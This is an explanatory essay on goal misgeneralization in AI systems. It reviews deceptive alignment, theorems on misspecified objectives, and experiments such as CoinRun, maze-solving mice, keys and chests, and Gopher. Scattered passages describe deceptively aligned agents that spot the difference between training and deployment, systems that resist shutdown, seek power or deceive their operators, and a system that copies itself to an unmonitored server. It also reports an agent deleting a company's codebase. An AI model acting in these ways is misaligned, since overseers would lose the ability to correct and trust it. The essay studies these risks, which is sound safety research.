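In Hubinger's tree, deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and a failure of objective robustness if it doesn't. It is not a failure of capability robustness, because the agent isn't making a mistake. The lunar lander goes wrong under distribution shift because it can't tell a red crater from a red landing pad, whereas a deceptively aligned agent looks for differences between training and use. A test like Barnett's could therefore miss deceptive alignment if the agent mistook the test for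 more training.

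## Why competent pursuit of the wrong goal is thought worse than breakdown

A deceptively aligned agent would be dangerous because it plans well. Alignment researchers make a more general argument of the same kind, that a system pursuing the wrong goal competently is worse than one that breaks down. It has four steps:

1. A system that breaks down in a new situation causes only accidents. Langosco and colleagues describe accidents due to incompetence as the only risk from capability failures.
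2. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Langosco and colleagues make this claim too, citing a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021).
3. Such a system may also resist correction, which was Mikulik's reason for considering it more dangerous in *2-D Robustness*.
4. Making a system's capabilities more robust is therefore good only if its objective is robust too. Mikulik drew this conclusion, and Ngo and colleagues later described how an improvement in capability could do harm.

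They all hedge. Langosco and colleagues, for example, write only that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous".

### How bad a wrong goal can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person wants more of every feature, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot keeps increasing the features in its goal for as long as it can. If it settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still reduce that feature to increase the ones in its goal.

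Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of an outcome is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 1, that diversity and well-being each start at 7, and that none of the four can fall below 0. The total is 16. The designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. This helps at first, and if all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran, the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features the system maximized.

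The fall from 16 to 14.1 is small because nothing in the example can go below 0. By the theorem, the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough and if changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

The theorem concerns a goal that designers specified incompletely and then never changed, whereas Langosco and colleagues apply it to goals that a system has learned. The extension seems reasonable, since the proof doesn't depend on where the robot's goal came from. But the goal must reward further effort without limit and leave out something that can get much worse. "Go right" in CoinRun doesn't meet these conditions, because an agent that has reached the right-hand end has nothing more to gain.

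A goal can be only slightly wrong and still lead to very bad behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable final goal by way of an intermediate one. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 1,000 and the wait lasts 10,000 steps, an average of about 0.1 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the agent 50 for each step at the intermediate goal, a twentieth of the final reward, the agent earns the most reward by staying there forever.

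*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most recent formal version of the argument. It compares two humanoid robots. One acts on the output of an untrained neural network, so it probably falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a reward function unrelated to what people want, which could mean rearranging the whole world. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, random behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

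A theorem by Marklund and colleagues gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. The minimum is the product of two quantities: one grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome, and the other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover. It must cover many because the agent will be unable to bring about most of them. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

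These enormous figures assume that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem covers an agent that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum would probably still be impractically large. They leave other forms of generalization to future work. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might infer what people want from much less information, so the minimum in practice is unclear.

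### Resistance to correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the bad outcome can be avoided if the robot leaves the features outside its goal as they are, or if the person revises the goal at regular intervals. Revising the goal works only if the robot doesn't interfere. But as Mikulik points out, almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Langosco and colleagues add that it may seek power or deceive its operators for similar reasons. An agent that keeps bumping into a wall doesn't resist in these ways, so its operators can retrain it.

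Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs that capable systems would seek power, but no public example of a system with a misaligned goal doing so. The evidence has changed since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls behavior that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing. It links some of this behavior, including sabotage, to badly specified objectives, so not all of it is evidence of goal misgeneralization.

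### When more competence makes things worse

An invented example shows when more competence helps. Suppose a system reaches the target it has chosen with probability c and otherwise breaks down, which is worth 0. With probability g the target is the right one, and reaching it is worth 1. Otherwise the target is wrong, and reaching it costs L. The expected value is

c × (g − (1 − g) × L)

Raising c increases this value only if the part in parentheses is positive, which means that g must be greater than L / (1 + L). If reaching a wrong target costs 1, the system needs a better than 50 percent chance of having the right one. If it costs 10, the system needs a chance above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Here is what happens when c doubles from 0.4 to 0.8:

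| Chance of the right target (g) | Cost of reaching a wrong target (L) | Value when c = 0.4 | Value when c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 10 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of pursuing the right goal, which would produce 1 unit of benefit. Doubling its competence doubles the expected net benefit if the wrong goal would do 1 unit of harm, but doubles the expected net loss if it would do 10. If the wrong goal could do 1,000 units of harm, the chance of the right goal would have to exceed 99.9 percent for added competence to help on average. The claim that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad therefore matters a great deal, because how sure designers need to be about the goal before they improve anything else depends on how bad the outcomes can be.

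Ngo and colleagues show how this could happen inside an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts what state will follow each action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses both to choose a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward. If the transition model is poor, the agent's plans fail, and improving that model makes the agent more competent. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model only helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

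A kitchen robot's reward model might give high reward to an empty sink because, in its training kitchen, the only way to empty the sink was to wash the dishes. Suppose the robot is then moved to a kitchen with a trash can. If it predicts the results of its actions badly, it may not recognize that the trash can is useful and may simply wash the dishes. If it predicts them well, it will recognize that throwing the dishes away empties the sink faster. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when a system has learned the wrong goal.

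In the invented example, the best level of competence is always either the highest or the lowest, but the content recommender did best at an intermediate level, before it had reduced diversity and well-being too much. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective can contain, however small, some objective within that limit is useful if the agent's capabilities are suitably restricted. Developers already restrict models in roughly this way when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself.

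Wrong goals may also be less common among the systems people use than among those they train. Hadshar notes that in realistic settings a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. A system that learned to call tumors malignant when the picture includes a ruler will do badly on more varied pictures, so people are unlikely to deploy it. Testing systems on varied inputs therefore raises g, but it can't screen out a wrong goal that produces the right behavior in every test.

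### What robustness research measures

If the argument is correct, whether making a system more robust also makes it safer depends on what "robust" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin isn't behaving as intended, so this definition requires objective robustness as well as capability robustness, and more robustness in this sense is always better.

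The usual measurements are narrower. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. With language models, they often look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful text against its developer's intentions. A benchmark can count how many attacks succeed, but a low count shows only that the model withstood those attacks, not which goal it would pursue in an untested situation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes breaking the research into separate sub-problems about robustness, partly because evaluations of alignment are ambiguous.

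Adversarial training can correct a wrong goal only if the search finds a situation that exposes it. In CoinRun, a search that can change only the image could help stop the agent from getting stuck, but it would never produce a level with the coin in a different place. A search that could also move the coin would soon find levels where the agent runs past it.

For a large model, nobody can list everything worth varying in a test. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* (2024) points out that there are so many possible inputs that a search can easily miss some kinds of failure. It tests an alternative called latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal representations instead of its inputs, so developers don't need an example that triggers the failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds that rewarding acceptable behavior in training ensures only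 that a model behaves acceptably on average, and only while the situations it meets stay the same as in training.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies the same gap in any argument that a system is safe because its training rewarded the right behavior. To close the gap, developers would have to show that training covered enough of the situations the system might meet, and it is unclear how they could.

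### Why alignment needs robust parts

Some researchers reply that alignment itself depends on robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. A reward model is one helper, and training will push the main system toward any outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The article rates this risk as high for most methods in which a helper supplies the training signal, and lower for methods that train a system to imitate people. It rates weaknesses in the main system as a smaller concern, since an aligned system that attackers can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous.

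In the invented example, making the main system more robust may raise only c, its chance of reaching whatever target it has. A more robust reward model raises g, the chance that the target is right. A monitor that is hard to fool lowers L, because it can stop the system before the damage grows. Robustness research could therefore make an AI system safer even if all of it went into helpers such as the reward model and the monitor.

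Training on hard cases can also improve the main system's goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats robust training as part of building an aligned model and focuses on finding cases that cause failures and adding them to the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

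Robustness may matter even if a system's goals are right. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that people could also use aligned AI to do catastrophic harm. They recommend robustness research, among other measures, to reduce the risk of such misuse.

### When breakdown is the greater danger

Even if breakdown causes only accidents, those accidents can be severe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. The loss would have been the same whether the agent was confused or competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) tries to improve a system's worst-case performance rather than its average performance, on the grounds that a single failure could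 be catastrophic.

In the invented example, breakdown was harmless, with a value of 0. If breakdown has a value of −B, raising competence helps whenever g is greater than (L − B) / (1 + L). For example, if a wrong target has a value of −10 and breakdown has a value of −5, as they might for a system controlling an aircraft, more competence helps when the chance of having the right target is above 45 percent, compared with 91 percent when breakdown is harmless. If breakdown is at least as bad as a wrong target, more competence always helps.

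*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects mistakes to be much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. When no adversary is involved, ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well, and similar practices have already made harm on that scale from human mistakes extremely unlikely. To guard against AI mistakes, the paper suggests making systems more capable, introducing them in stages, checking their actions automatically, and keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes.

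A commenter on *2-D Robustness* likewise expected capability failures to disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures get worse. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives some evidence against the first prediction. It describes an opponent trained to exploit the Go program KataGo. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, even though its training used less than 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

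## 2021: the first experiments with game-playing agents

In 2021, a team that met through AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for research projects, ran versions of the experiments that Hubinger and Barnett had proposed. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, May 2021) reported agents that stayed competent in altered games while pursuing the wrong objective. The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a different order of authors. The team last revised it in January 2023.

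All the experiments use CoinRun or other games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Koch and colleagues needed agents whose skills would still work when the game changed, and an agent can't do well in Procgen by memorizing a few levels. Each agent normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The agents had no memory, so they chose each action from the current picture alone.

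The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each round of training can change the policy. In these experiments, PPO gave no further credit for making a successful action more likely once its probability had risen by a fifth within a round.

The researchers tested each trained agent on levels with one thing changed, so that the rewarded goal and a proxy for it no longer coincided.

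### CoinRun

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin still sometimes hit it by accident, which makes the result harder to score. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment while testing a method of their own. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

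Langosco and colleagues include a baseline for the same reason, in which the coin is invisible. An agent that can't see the coin still runs into it sometimes, so collecting a visible coin is evidence of pursuing it only if the agent does so more often than in the baseline. Because an agent can also collect coins by accident while ignoring them, the share of levels in which it misses the coin understates how often it ignores the coin. Scores from different versions of the experiment aren't directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues' score differs a good deal from the original one, and one of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two studies used different baselines.

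To find out how much the training levels would have to change to prevent the failure, Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, then tested each agent with the coin always placed randomly. Randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, produced a large improvement, even though "go right" still worked perfectly in the other 98,000.

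Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, read the preprint's graph as showing that misplacing 2 percent of the coins cut the goal failures to about a third, but he also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often. He guessed that a few misplaced coins might teach an agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, without making it good at doing so. A simpler explanation may be that agents spend longer among the monsters when they turn back for a coin.

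Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same failure. When they spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to go after coins throughout the level, even in parts where it had never seen one.

### Cheese in the corner

The first maze experiment adapted Hubinger's 2019 proposal. A mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a new computer-generated maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, but it could be anywhere during the test. In the test, the mouse still went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

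The maze experiment demonstrates competence better than CoinRun in one respect, because the agent has to find a different route to the corner in every maze, while running right in CoinRun takes nearly the same sequence of key presses in every level.

Langosco and colleagues again varied the training, letting the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner. This helped only once the region was quite large. It isn't clear why the agent needed so much more variety in the maze than in CoinRun. One difference is that the CoinRun experiment put a few coins anywhere, whereas the maze experiment kept all the cheese near the corner. But Shah and colleagues kept all their coins near the right-hand end and still got an agent that pursued them everywhere.

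An agent trained with cheese placed in a medium-sized region does not have a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the original mouse agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in the top right of the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese about 71 percent of the time.

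The mouse's choices weren't random. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time, while a statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork in the route to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, so nearby cheese attracted the mouse even if the path to it was long. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found something similar in another simple environment. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain which one they chose.

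"The mouse learned to go to the corner" therefore fairly describes the agent whose cheese never moved, but the other agents only tended to go there.

Later researchers have also used the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, rebuilds it with mazes of a fixed size and a simpler layout.

### Color or shape

CoinRun and the first maze tested whether an agent would go to a familiar position or to an object. The second maze experiment placed the goal at random during training, so the agent could not learn to seek a fixed position. The agent trained to reach a yellow line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the old color and the old shape. It chose the color in 89 percent of 102 trials. In the 2021 preprint, the agent trained with a yellow gem and was tested with a yellow star and a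 red gem, and it also went for the yellow object.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The agent is competently collecting the wrong thing if they wanted lines, but it has generalized perfectly if they wanted yellow things. Training did not distinguish between these two goals. Koch and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's inductive bias, its tendency to learn one solution rather than another that fits equally well.

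*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a complication in the explanation that such agents prefer color to shape. The software shrinks the game's picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow gems might just be a preference for visible objects.

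They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Each training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as did most of the next 100, which differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the training levels. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents switched to the line.

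Their proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores color. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid. Either works perfectly in training, and which one the agent ends up using is arbitrary. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as a yellow one, so an agent that uses that grid moves to the line and appears to choose by shape. An agent that uses the red grid can hardly detect the green line, so it moves to the yellow gem and appears to choose by color.

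This account doesn't explain everything. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, a weaker relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. They also found oddities that appeared in only one agent out of 512.

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. They used different objects and larger pictures, at 128 by 128 pixels, so the 89 percent figure applies only to one set of objects in one maze. The more general finding is that an agent will choose competently between two objects when its designers never decided which it should prefer.

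### Keys and chests

The last experiment was Barnett's. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In a level with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, the agent could open at most 5 chests, so every key was worth having and a chest was never far away. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

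The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys were useless, and collecting them reduced the agent's reward because training discounted rewards by 0.1 percent per step. A chest opened 100 steps late was therefore worth about 10 percent less. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of the level trying to collect the keys shown in the top right corner of the screen, which are only a display of the keys it is carrying.

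Koch and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi suggested that the goal might instead be to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent would open the remaining chests if it didn't get stuck on its own inventory. On Shimi's reading the failure is less severe, because the agent still aims to open chests but goes about it inefficiently. This makes the result the least clear-cut of the four. It is also the only one in which the proxy was imperfect in training, since an agent that ignored chests would have done badly.

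### The actor and the critic

So far "the agent" has meant whatever chooses the actions, but PPO as used here trains a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The critic gives a single number that estimates future reward.

During training, the algorithm compares the reward that each action leads to with the critic's estimate. The critic does not choose actions. Both outputs use the same layers to process the picture, but they may respond to different things in it.

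Earlier researchers had analyzed a network trained on the ordinary CoinRun game, and its critic seemed to give a higher estimate because of the coin. This suggested that the critic might have learned that the coin mattered and only the actor had missed it. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) investigated this in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post that accompanied the preprint (jbkjr is Koch's username). They first ran the earlier researchers' published network on levels with the coin moved, and it ran past the coin just as their own agents did. When they then used the same analysis tools on those levels, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate.

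A simpler test was to plot the critic's estimate through a whole level. It may have risen a little near the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the right-hand end. That would have been correct in training, where an agent next to the wall was about to get the coin. But in a test level with the coin far behind, the estimate should be close to zero, because this agent won't go back.

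At this point, the actor and the critic both seem to have learned the wall as their goal. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their goals differed by making the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or at least stayed nearby. Instead, it passed through in all 114 trials, so the true rate of exceptions is very probably below 3 percent.

The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The coin, the wall and the rightward direction coincided in training, and the two parts of the network learned different proxies for the coin. This is a problem for inferring an agent's goal from its critic, an appealing method because the critic's output already rates how good a situation is. Here, the method would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go next.

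### Hilton's criticism of the evidence

Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers who had built the analysis tools, commented on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His criticisms concerned the attempt to look inside the network:

- CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions. The published network had trained on the original, but the levels with the moved coin came from the Procgen version, which lacks two small squares that show the agent's speed. The network was therefore facing a bigger change than the researchers realized.
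- They had used the altered levels twice, once to pick out the most important features in the network and once to measure how much each feature affected the critic. A coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little to make the list.
- If the coin did affect the critic less, either the network was failing to detect the coin or it was detecting it and giving it less weight. The analysis couldn't distinguish these.
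- The tools illustrate a feature with the pictures that activate it most. Coins can fill those pictures even if the feature responds to them only weakly.

These points weaken the claim that the coin had stopped mattering to the critic. jbkjr and Langosco had themselves called the results on features somewhat inconclusive. The points weaken the finding about the wall much less, because plotting the critic's estimate doesn't require choosing features, and the permeable-wall test measures only where the agent goes. The first point also doesn't apply to agents trained on the Procgen version.

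The ICML version includes maps of which parts of the picture most affect the critic's estimate. It concludes from them only that the end wall appears to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

### Whether the agents could have known better

The obvious objection to the CoinRun experiment is that the agent never had any evidence that the coin mattered. A person who had played only the training levels, without instructions, might also run past the coin. Hubinger had worried beforehand that an experiment like this would be trivial.

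Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but they reply that this is the problem. The designers knew which goal they meant and the reward was correct, yet the agent couldn't tell from the training data which goal that was. Koch and colleagues expect more realistic environments to contain many such coincidences, which designers may not notice. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that the failure will occur in problems people care about.

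The reply is good, but the other experiments are a more direct answer to the complaint, because in some of them the agent did have evidence that the proxy was wrong. Collecting a key never earned a reward in any level. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied had trained on cheese that moved around within its five-by-five area, so going to the exact corner often earned nothing, yet in the test it still sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. Such evidence does appear to help, as the misplaced coins did in CoinRun, but a small amount isn't always enough.

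### A goal or a habit

A second objection is that "move right" isn't a goal, since a wind-up toy can also move right without pursuing any objective.

Koch and colleagues reply that a behavioral objective only has to help predict what a system does, a standard they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The CoinRun agent has a behavioral objective by this standard, because if we assume it is trying to get to the right-hand end, we can predict that it will jump over a pit, wait for a monster and climb a box. The 2022 version also proposes a formal way to tell goal-directed behavior from other behavior.

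The permeable wall arguably supports the skeptic's view. An agent whose goal was to be at the end of the level would have had a reason to stop there, but this one kept going. The random program that Armstrong and colleagues used also supports that view, because it had no goal in any sense and collected nearly as many coins. It only moved right and couldn't dodge anything, so it didn't necessarily play as well as the agent, but its result shows that little of the agent's score depended on pursuing a goal.

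The mouse's behavior in the maze is harder to explain as a habit. Mini and colleagues looked inside its network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of processing track where the cheese is. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent if the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese, though it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner.

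A fixed habit doesn't have a destination that someone can edit. But Mini and colleagues located the part of the network that tracks the cheese, which is the goal its designers intended. They didn't find an equivalent part that tracks the corner. So there is good evidence that these agents can contain something like a goal, but rather less evidence that the unintended behavior comes from one.

### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

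Koch and colleagues say their main inspiration was the work on mesa-optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues, but they don't claim to have produced a mesa-optimizer. Their experiments measure behavior rather than internal search, and an agent can move right without any internal search. They treat mesa-optimizers as a noteworthy special case of a broader problem, much as Shah had recommended in 2019.

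Without a mesa-optimizer, the CoinRun result couldn't be called a failure of inner alignment in the narrow sense. The preprint used Hubinger's broader term, "objective robustness", but warned that a better way of classifying the failures might replace it. The ICML version adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from a forthcoming paper by Shah and colleagues.

The new name, "goal misgeneralization", suits the experiments better because it describes what happened without implying anything about how the network works inside. "Objective robustness" referred to a property that the agents lacked, and readers could easily mistake it for another kind of robustness to noise or attack. Langosco and colleagues renamed the other failure to match, so when a change of contrast made an agent fail, they now called it a "capability generalization failure".

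## 2022: goal misgeneralization as a general problem of learning

Langosco and colleagues, who took the new name from a paper by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, had tested only game-playing agents. In that paper, published in October 2022, Shah and colleagues argue that any system that learns can fail in the same way. Their examples range from agents in small grid games to large language models.

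### Two settings with the same score

Training looks for a setting of a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, that scores well on the training data. Shah and colleagues start from the possibility that two settings score equally well there but behave differently in a later test. Because the scores are equal, which setting training finds depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw this in their mazes, where changing only the random seed could switch an agent's apparent preference from color to shape.

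Nothing in this description mentions rewards or actions, so it applies equally to a network that labels pictures or continues a text. It also covers plain breakdown, since one of the two settings may simply stop working in the test. To pick out the cases where a wrong goal is at fault, Shah and colleagues define two terms:

- A model is **capable** of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean a little more training or a better prompt.
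- A model's behavior is **consistent with a goal** in some setting if the model already does well at that task there, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior during testing is consistent with a different goal instead.

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin seems to fit. Its behavior is consistent with getting to the right-hand end and not with getting the coin. It can already jump, climb and dodge, so some extra training on levels with misplaced coins would presumably teach it to fetch them much sooner than a new network could learn the game. The condition about capability matters because an agent can also miss the coin for lack of skill. If reaching the coin required a kind of jump the agent had never learned, its arrival at the right-hand end would be weak evidence about its goal.

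These definitions also work for a model that only produces text, unlike the formal test of goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. "Quickly" and "well" have no fixed thresholds, so two people could classify a borderline case differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats one part of the problem more formally, using the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where training leaves two goals indistinguishable.

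### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid collecting apples, which are worth 1 point each, while monsters chase it. The agent loses a point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which shields were very important, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. The agents correctly collected shields early on, but they kept picking up many shields after the monsters were gone instead of switching completely to apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to learn what to do once the monsters were gone, switched almost entirely to apples.

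Both groups played the same game for the same reward, which gave no points for picking up a shield. As with the keys and chests, the agents learned to pursue something that was useful throughout training and kept pursuing it after it became useless. The result is again a matter of degree, because the agents with the short training still collected some apples.

### An agent that creates its own distribution shift

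In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees and keeps learning for as long as it runs, so there is no separate test. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy is to chop slowly enough to keep the forest alive. The agent instead learned to chop as fast as possible and drove the trees extinct.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a forest with room for ten trees grows a new one every 10 steps when it is nearly full, but only every 100 steps when it is nearly bare. An agent that fells one tree every 10 steps gets about 100 trees in 1,000 steps. An agent that fells all ten in the first 30 steps is far ahead at that point, but it gets only about ten more in the remaining 970.

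An unskilled agent can't chop trees fast enough to thin the forest. While the agent was still learning, chopping faster therefore always earned more reward, and "chop as fast as possible" required the same behavior as "get as much wood as possible in the long run". The two goals required different behavior only once the agent became good enough to use up the trees. The agent's own skill changed the environment in this example, whereas the researchers changed it in the others.

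Continual learning does not guarantee that a system will correct its mistakes. This agent recovered because the trees eventually grew back, but *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post by the same team, points out that recovery would have been impossible if the rules had kept extinct trees from returning. The post treats every moment at which a system acts as a test, and everything before it as training. A more capable system might then take an action that ends the training, such as running a copy of itself on a server where nothing updates it.

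One could also blame the failure in Tree Gridworld on poor foresight rather than a wrong goal, because a simple learning agent can't predict that the forest will run out until it has seen this happen. By the definition above, which explanation is right depends on how quickly someone could have tuned the agent, at the height of its chopping, to chop sustainably.

### "What's 6?"

People can teach a large language model a task by putting a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing any of its parameters. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this method on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The model has to ask the user for the values of x and y before it can answer.

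Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still always asked the user at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

The ten examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you need" and the rule "ask for whatever you need, and always ask something". Expressions with one or three unknowns don't distinguish the two rules either, but they do show that Gopher could still find out what it needed and do the arithmetic in situations its examples hadn't covered.

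"Goal" may seem too grand a word for this, because a question came before the answer in all ten examples and the model could simply be continuing that pattern. Shah and colleagues can accept this because their definition doesn't require a goal inside the network, but that means a rather superficial habit can count as goal misgeneralization.

The definition excludes some failures. The same team suspected that a language model which had been summarizing news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did invent facts, but the team's overall impression was that it was behaving strangely rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal, and they left the experiment out of the paper.

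### Following the wrong guide

The agent that visited colored spheres by following an expert came from earlier DeepMind research on cultural transmission, in which one agent picks up a skill from another. The correct order was random in each episode, and the agent received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one. The expert always knew the order, but it disappeared at a random point in the episode and the agent had to continue alone. The agent never trained with an expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order.

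Shah and colleagues call the misleading partner in their test an "anti-expert". It visited the spheres in the worst possible order, and the agent, by following it, did far worse than a random policy. This is good evidence of competence, because an agent moving at random will sometimes reach the correct sphere, and doing reliably worse than that takes some skill.

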